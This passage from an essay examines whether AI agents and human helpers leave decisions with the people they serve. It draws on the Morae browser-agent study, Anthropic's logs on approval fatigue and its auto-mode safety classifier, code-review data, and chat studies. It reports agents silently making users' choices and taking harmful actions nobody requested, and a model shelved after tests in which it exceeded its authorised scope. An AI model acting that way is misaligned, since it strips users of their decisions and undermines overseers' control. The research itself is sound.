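As with the cooking, a supporter of the claim can count this as an executional loss. The result also comes from a small group using one machine, and satisfaction is not the same as control. Manual control also left the user some decisions, such as whether to take the cup by the handle or the rim. She would make these as she went, much as the woman with rheumatism used to decide about the salt.

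If executional autonomy means doing the fetching with one's own body, a person who cannot move her arms lacks it in both modes. Yet the users evidently felt a difference between steering and pointing, which is easier to explain if executional autonomy includes acting through a machine that responds to every movement of the user's controls.

Feeding involves more decisions per minute, including which bite comes next, when it arrives and how it enters the mouth, and a bad decision can cause choking or injury. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, published by Bhattacharjee and colleagues in 2020, examined what people with mobility impairments wanted from a feeding robot at different levels of autonomy. Participants showed no preference for a partly autonomous robot over one with low autonomy. They preferred to control the robot by voice when eating alone and through a web interface when eating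 with others, presumably because voice commands would interrupt conversation.

As the robot's autonomy increased, it took over some of the timing and the choice of technique as well as the movement, so decisional and executional autonomy changed together. The researchers also asked people to consider the risk of errors when comparing the levels, and a user may want less autonomy from a robot because she does not trust it to find her mouth. That preference might disappear with a more reliable robot.

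*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-Assisted Feeding System for Out-of-Lab Use* (2025), by Nanavati and colleagues, includes a five-day trial in one user's home. They concluded that unexpected problems will occur and that users can overcome them if they can change how much the robot does on its own. The study did not compare fixed levels of autonomy, so it provides little evidence about which level people would choose. It does support the idea that taking over part of the task can help users get what they chose. For example, if the robot keeps missing the grape a user asked for, she can guide the fork herself to get it.

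### Four people and 638 requests

The experiment most directly relevant to AI agents, reported in *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), began with a study of what goes wrong when people use them. Four people who were blind or had low vision used a browser agent for a week. The agent was adapted from TaxyAI, an open-source program that turns typed requests into clicks and text entries on a web page. The participants submitted 638 different requests, of which 576 were for tasks that the websites allowed, such as booking hotels and editing slides.

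The agent reported finishing 484 of the 576 tasks. The researchers judged only 189 of these correct. Another 113 were plain failures, such as adding an item to the cart as the cheapest without sorting by price. The remaining 182 involved a choice that the user had not settled. In 107 of those, the request left out something necessary, such as the date of a flight, and in the other 75, several options fitted the request equally well. When one participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, the agent picked one of several at the same price and did not mention the other flavours.

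In interviews afterwards, participants turned out to have been unaware of the alternatives in 95 per cent of such situations. One said she would never have known without the interview. The four had lost decisions they did not know they had, which is different from delegating them. By contrast, the 93-year-old woman whose daughter chose her blouses knew the shop had others.

As a safeguard, the researchers had already instructed the agent to ask for confirmation before the last step of anything with outside effects, such as a purchase, but not before adding an item to a cart. A user who confirmed the purchase of the water would have approved it without learning that there had been a choice of flavour.

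The interviews also included a small comparison between the agent and a screen reader, which reads the contents of a page aloud. Each participant tried six tasks. They completed 40 per cent of them with the agent, at about 42 seconds per task, and 25 per cent with the screen reader alone, at about 217 seconds. The agent took over the clicking, but it also took over some decisions without the participants noticing, which nobody had intended.

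The count of 182 depends on what the researchers considered a choice. They classed a task as wrongly completed if the agent had picked one of several equal options, but some users would, for example, be happy with any flavour of a drink. The participants might have considered many of these tasks finished.

### How Morae detects a choice

Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses when it reaches a decision the user has not made. At each step, a language model that can also read images receives the user's request, the current state of the web page and a record of the agent's actions so far. The procedure has three stages.

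In the first stage, the model classifies each planned action as critical or non-critical. An action is critical if it involves the user's preferences or uncovers information needed to tell whether there is a choice to make. For the sparkling water, sorting the results by price is critical because it shows whether several bottles share the lowest price.

In the second, the model writes questions about possible ambiguities and answers them. The questions might cover whether several products meet the request, or whether the request leaves out something the site requires. The possible answers are yes, no, "unanswerable and proceed" and "not important and proceed". An ambiguity indicator, *A(i)*, is 1 if any answer is yes and 0 otherwise. A second indicator, *I(i)*, is 1 if the agent has recorded enough detail for the user to make an informed decision.

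The third stage combines these into a rule:

- if critical actions remain, carry them out;
- if *A(i)* = 1 and *I(i)* = 1, pause and ask the user;
- if *A(i)* = 1 and *I(i)* = 0, gather more details from the page;
- if *A(i)* = 0, carry on with the plan.

In the water example, the agent sorts by price and finds that three bottles tie. It has recorded their prices but not their flavours or ratings, so if it asked the user to choose now, the options would sound identical. It collects those details before pausing. The user then hears a tone and finds a small form with labelled options that a screen reader can read. For a flight request without a date, the form would list the missing details and the default values.

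The second indicator partly solves the problem with the nephew's hotels, because it makes the agent look for relevant differences before it asks. But the model still judges which differences are relevant, and if it answers "not important and proceed", the agent goes ahead without asking the user.

### Finding the right moment to pause

The researchers tested Morae's pausing on 256 of the tasks their four participants had submitted. Half contained an unsettled choice, and on these an agent succeeded if it paused at exactly the step the researchers had marked. On the rest, it succeeded if it finished the task without pausing. They ran every task three times with each agent, comparing Morae with Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, and with simpler versions of Morae's method.

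The table gives the results as percentages. Precision is the share of an agent's pauses that came at the right step, and recall is the share of the necessary pauses that the agent made.

| Agent | Success, pause needed | Success, no pause needed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to pause when a choice is unclear | 18.0 | 33.1 | 60.0 | 18.6 |
| Questions written once, at the start | 32.3 | 25.0 | 30.2 | 40.8 |
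| New questions at every step, no planning | 41.1 | 27.9 | 32.6 | 57.9 |
| Operator | 50.8 | 55.5 | 58.7 | 59.1 |
| Morae | 65.6 | 44.8 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

In the first row, Peng and colleagues told the model to pause whenever the user's preferences seemed unclear and gave it three examples, but it still missed about four in five of the choices. Recognising a decision was harder for the model than being willing to ask about it. This matters for anyone who hopes to protect users' decisions with a sentence in an agent's instructions.

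Morae did best on tasks that needed a pause, but Operator did better on those that didn't, so their overall success rates were close, at 55.2 and 53.1 per cent. Morae still missed three choices in ten, and two in five of its pauses came too early or had no good reason. An assistant who asked the woman with rheumatism "Skins on or off?" at the wrong moment that often would soon annoy her. These results are for 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better. On tasks with a choice, success meant only that the agent had stopped in the right place, so the success rates don't measure whether it then did what the user asked.

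### Ten users and three agents

Ten other people who were blind or had low vision, aged 28 to 55, then used Morae, Operator and a current version of TaxyAI in two-hour video sessions. They had nine tasks on Target's shopping site, Google Calendar and Google Docs, such as adding the highest-rated beer to a cart, changing the details of an event and inserting page numbers. The researchers varied the order of the agents so that practice would not favour one of them. Participants then gave ratings from 1 to 7, with 7 the most positive.

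| Average result | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.92 | 2.98 | 4.03 |
| Diversity of choices (entropy) | 0.22 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| Time, in seconds | 55.7 | 86.6 | 129.4 |
| Rated awareness of the agent's actions | 3.5 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Rated awareness of results | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Rated usefulness | 3.2 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
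| Rated confidence in using it alone | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.6 |

Morae also scored 6.7 for control over choices, significantly higher than the other two, and all ten participants preferred it. The agent did the clicking in all three conditions, so the main difference was how much deciding it left to the user. The study is therefore good evidence that the way a helper works affects how many of the decisions in a task people keep after handing it over.

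The number of choices that matched users' preferences is the most relevant result because it comes closest to measuring effective decision. Diversity, measured as entropy, is harder to interpret. Entropy is zero if everyone ends up with the same product and rises as their choices spread out. Peng and colleagues take higher entropy to indicate more autonomy, but an agent that picked beers at random would also score well. Here the two measures rose together, which makes their interpretation more plausible.

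Pausing added time, and participants spent about 43 seconds longer with Morae than with Operator. Their 129 seconds with Morae was still well below the 217 seconds that the four earlier participants took with only a screen reader, though those were different people doing different tasks. If the comparison roughly holds, these users could get most of their decisions back in less time than it would take to do the tasks themselves.

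The main weakness is that Morae differed from the other two agents in more than its pauses. It played sounds for clicks and typing, confirmed when a task was complete, and could check the result with a second model. Operator showed its work through a stream of images from a remote browser, which a screen reader cannot read. Some of Morae's lead in awareness, and perhaps in completed tasks, must come from these differences. The sample was also small, the researchers were testing their own system, and they analysed the ratings with a test meant for separate groups, although the same ten people had used all three agents. Comparing Morae with an otherwise identical version that never paused would have isolated the effect of asking.

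Participants disagreed about how often they wanted to be asked. One was comfortable with an agent that carries on by itself but thought other blind users might want more frequent pauses, and suggested letting each user set the level. Another wanted the agent to indicate how confident it was in the options it offered. Peng and colleagues propose scoring how necessary each pause is, so that the agent would pause more readily for a payment than for scrolling. They acknowledge that most of their tasks needed only one clarification. Planning the nephew's weekend would need several, because the train, hotel and budget affect one another.

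Morae also answers questions about how to do a task by hand, including the keyboard shortcuts for the user's own screen reader. The four participants in the first study had asked for this so that they would not be stuck when the agent failed. They were glad to let the agent do the clicking but wanted to be able to take over, for much the same reason that a person with a personal assistant wants to be able to hire another one.

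### The comparison that is still missing

None of these experiments held all the decisions constant and changed only who did the task. The robotic arm experiment came closest, and its users missed doing the task themselves even though they got the object they had chosen. Similarly, players who gave the orders in the multiplayer games wished they could act too. Neither result shows that people who hand over carrying out a task end up with fewer effective decisions.

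The first Morae study suggests how that can happen. Someone who searches for sparkling water herself will probably come across the flavours, even with a slow screen reader, but she may never learn of them if the agent does the searching. Morae restored some of that information by having the agent stop and describe the options, but the descriptions could not include anything the model had classed as unimportant.

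A direct test would be possible with people who can do a task but find it tiring. On some mornings the woman with rheumatism may be able to manage her own buttons. She could name her clothes the night before and toss a coin in the morning to decide whether she dresses herself or instructs her assistant. Over a couple of months, a researcher could compare the two kinds of morning by how often she ended up in the clothes she had named, how often she changed her mind halfway and got what she then wanted, and how she rated her control over the morning. Changes of mind would be especially informative, because a person may drop a wish more readily if she has to explain it to an assistant who is already holding the clothes she first chose.

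Women who can never manage the buttons could not take part. They cannot do the task alone even without an assistant, so the useful comparison for them is between an assistant who asks and waits for the answer and one who does not. Morae tested something like this with software. A trial with human assistants could do the same by training half of them to stop wherever the person they are helping might want something different.

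## Records of how people use AI agents

The maker of an AI agent can log each time the agent pauses and what the user does next, whereas a researcher studying human helpers has to train the helpers and then watch. These logs cover far more people than any experiment, and most of those people are doing their own work. Software work is heavily overrepresented because programmers took up agents first, and the typical user asks an agent to fix a bug.

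### Approving and interrupting

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, reads files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026 it asked permission before each step unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the company's logs to compare newer and more experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop.

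Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch, stepping in when something goes wrong. That would be a sensible way to stay in charge. The woman with rheumatism does not need an assistant of many years to announce each sleeve, because she can speak up when he reaches for the wrong one. But the approval and interruption figures are both averages, and some experienced users may approve everything without watching while others interrupt constantly. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it, and Anthropic notes that they may give it harder tasks.

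Users' reasons for interrupting agents are more informative. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, the user found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in 5 per cent the user wanted to change the requirements. Only the users changing requirements had plainly made a new decision, though some corrections must have involved one too.

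In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13 per cent) or to get approval (11 per cent). These stops return decisions to the user, although a choice between approaches, like "Tomato or leek?", includes only the options the agent has thought of. In about a third of its stops, the agent asked for diagnostic information, test results, or a password or other access. The user then had to do the fetching, which is the assistant's job in the dressing case.

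The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic concedes that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments. The tests of Morae measured whether stops came at the right moments.

Anthropic has less information about the agents that other businesses build on its models, because it sees their actions one at a time. In a sample of 998,481 actions, software engineering accounted for almost half. Some human involvement was apparent in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People seem to be least involved in complex tasks, which probably contain the most choices.

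### When approval becomes a habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, possibly because nearly everything the agent proposes is fine. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But many users had already stopped the agent from asking about some of these. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule allowing certain commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The remaining prompts should therefore have needed slightly more thought.

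Users treat plans differently from separate commands, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This supports the claim about assistance, because it suggests that people see the plan as theirs to decide and the separate commands as the agent's to handle. A person with a trusted assistant might divide the work similarly. Some of the rejections may only ask for one line to change, but even then the user has read the plan.

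Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. To measure how well people check, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

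The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people working with their own files might check more carefully. The decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue, although bored testers may tire faster than programmers who care about the result.

Anthropic published the study to support a product change. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user had chosen otherwise. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each step and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It stopped 89 per cent of the commands the testers saw. The developer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe, but pointed out that the other 11 per cent would still have gone through.

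A check like this protects users from harm, which is different from protecting their decisions. It might stop the nephew's agent from cancelling his other reservation, but it would not block a hotel beside a motorway, which would do no harm. For a few actions, such as sending private code to an outside site, the classifier is designed never to approve. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command by hand, so the person who decides also has to act.

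Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each action could do and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Flagged sessions are unusual, and users choose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people who use each mode. Still, in many of the manual sessions with such an action, the user had presumably approved something they never asked for.

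### Reviewing the work afterwards

Programmers usually get another chance to decide after the agent has finished. They submit a change to shared code as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before anyone merges it into the product. A team could let agents write nearly all its code and still decide what goes into the product, as long as people read the proposals.

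In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The company supplied the records, including 196,212 pull requests, but took no part in the analysis. By the end of the study period, about nine in ten pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work.

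| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that humans approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

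Output per developer roughly doubled, but the tools do not account for all of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. They could not randomise who used the tools, and they are more confident about the direction of the effect than about its size. Across the company, pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of people reviewing them by only 1.5, so each reviewer faced about twice as many.

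Nearly all of the human review that was lost was review with written comments. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention to give.

A reviewer who reads a change and finds nothing wrong may leave no comment, so silence doesn't prove neglect. Developers may also have read the agent's work carefully before submitting it, which the review figures don't count. He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests were as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. The decline therefore seems to result from volume rather than special trust in agents. Late in the period, the company also began to route some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, deliberately delegating the decision.

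The merge rate fell only slightly, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss slower damage. Working code can also contain choices that nobody on the team made. If an agent sorts a customer's invoices oldest first, nothing breaks and nobody reverses the change, although the team might have preferred newest first if asked.

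Evidence from open-source software is less clear about the role of AI. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a small number of prolific contributors may account for much of it.

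### Research under human direction

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people "still set our research priorities", choose which findings to follow up, and make the final decision on releasing a system. The company says its agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI also found that, over six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged the researchers' sessions, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

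The statement and the figure can both be true, since a person can set the aim and still have to correct the work halfway, as the woman did when she tasted her soup. The interventions somewhat support the statement, because they show that researchers were often paying attention. But an intervention could be a technical fix or a change of aim, and a single figure for both does not show how much people decided. In the remaining successful tasks nobody intervened, either because the first instruction was good enough or because nobody looked.

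High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, but the amount of text is a poor measure of decisions. A four-word instruction such as "Drop the second experiment" may determine how a month is spent, while the code for one experiment may run to thousands of lines. Agents are also doing more of every kind of research work, including analysis, so researchers who judge which results to pursue may depend on an agent's account of those results.

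By mid-August 2026 the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human labour, too much for anyone to follow line by line. Fortune (2026) reports that a few users seem comfortable with many agents, while most use them more sparingly and hesitantly, so few researchers are close to the average.

Human direction also requires an agent that keeps to its instructions. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Such behaviour breaks the condition that the helper does what the person has instructed. If an assistant fastens the woman's buttons and then clears out her wardrobe, the second act does not carry out any decision of hers.

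### When the AI decides and the person acts

In private life, people often ask an AI what to do and then do it themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. These were chats, not agent sessions, and a first filter removed purely technical ones. Claude then rated the rest for signs that a user might form false beliefs, adopt values not their own, or act against their values.

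The last of these, which Sharma and colleagues call "action distortion potential", arises when users largely delegate value-laden actions to the AI. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages and advised users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users asked what to say, appeared to send the text largely unchanged, and came back for the next instruction.

This reverses the dressing case. The user presses "send" and so keeps full executional autonomy, but the AI chooses the words and the timing. Someone who judged autonomy by who performs the act would miss the problem.

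According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe cases occurred in about 1 in 6,000 conversations, moderate ones in 1 in 113, and mild ones in 1 in 47. A mild case may only involve asking "should I send this now?", which leaves the decision with the user. In a severe case, the user hands over many decisions in several parts of life. Anthropic describes users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency because they usually asked for the scripts and seldom objected to them.

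Handing over a decision can itself be an exercise of autonomy, as it was for the woman who left decisions about her blouses to her daughter. Sharma and colleagues accept this, and count deference as harmful only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that conflict with the person's values. They also say that losing a skill need not disempower anyone, which is close to the claim about assistance. Their example is people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

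Their example of a misaligned action resembles the typist's letter. A man who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft his public comment. The draft misstates his position, and he submits it. His judgement is intact, but the comment does not express it.

Some users regretted messages they had sent and told Claude things like "it wasn't me". About 18 of every 100,000 conversations contained signs that a user had acted in a way they did not stand by. The true figure is probably higher, because few people return to a chat to report that a message went badly.

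Sharma and colleagues also looked at over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Ratings were well below average where users had apparently acted against their values, partly because regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify these cases. A favourable rating at the time is therefore weak evidence that a user will stand by the decision later.

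Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of potential disempowerment, about 8 per cent, while the rate for software development was below 1 per cent. The best records of agents at work come from software development, where handing over personal decisions matters least. An agent that both writes and sends a message would remove the user's last chance to reconsider.

### Two users with the same log

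A log of approvals may not show whether the user or the agent made the decision. Suppose two men each ask an agent to book a train, and each taps "approve" six seconds after it shows its choice. One looked up the trains that morning and only needs to see that the agent has found the 18:30 at the usual price. He set a goal and checked the result against it, so the decision is his in every sense that matters to the claim about assistance. The other would have approved any train, so he has handed over the choice, perhaps without meaning to. Both are approvers under the five user roles, and their logs are identical.

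Two users who approve the same plan may differ in what they would have done if the agent had proposed something else, but a log contains only what it did propose. A long record helps a little, because frequent refusals show that a user is able to refuse. The 39 per cent of plans that users reject are therefore better evidence that users are deciding than any number of approvals. A user who never refuses may have an excellent agent or may have stopped checking its plans.

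Anthropic tested this directly by planting a command that people should refuse. A company could test preferences in the same way, with users who had agreed to it. The agent would occasionally propose a hotel that broke one of the user's own instructions, then correct itself before any payment.

Logs also leave out what happens before and after the session. Anthropic acknowledges that a business may check an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. The man who approved any train might read the confirmation later and change the booking on the train company's site. Logs also don't show what the user knew about the options before making the request, which Peng and colleagues needed interviews to find out.
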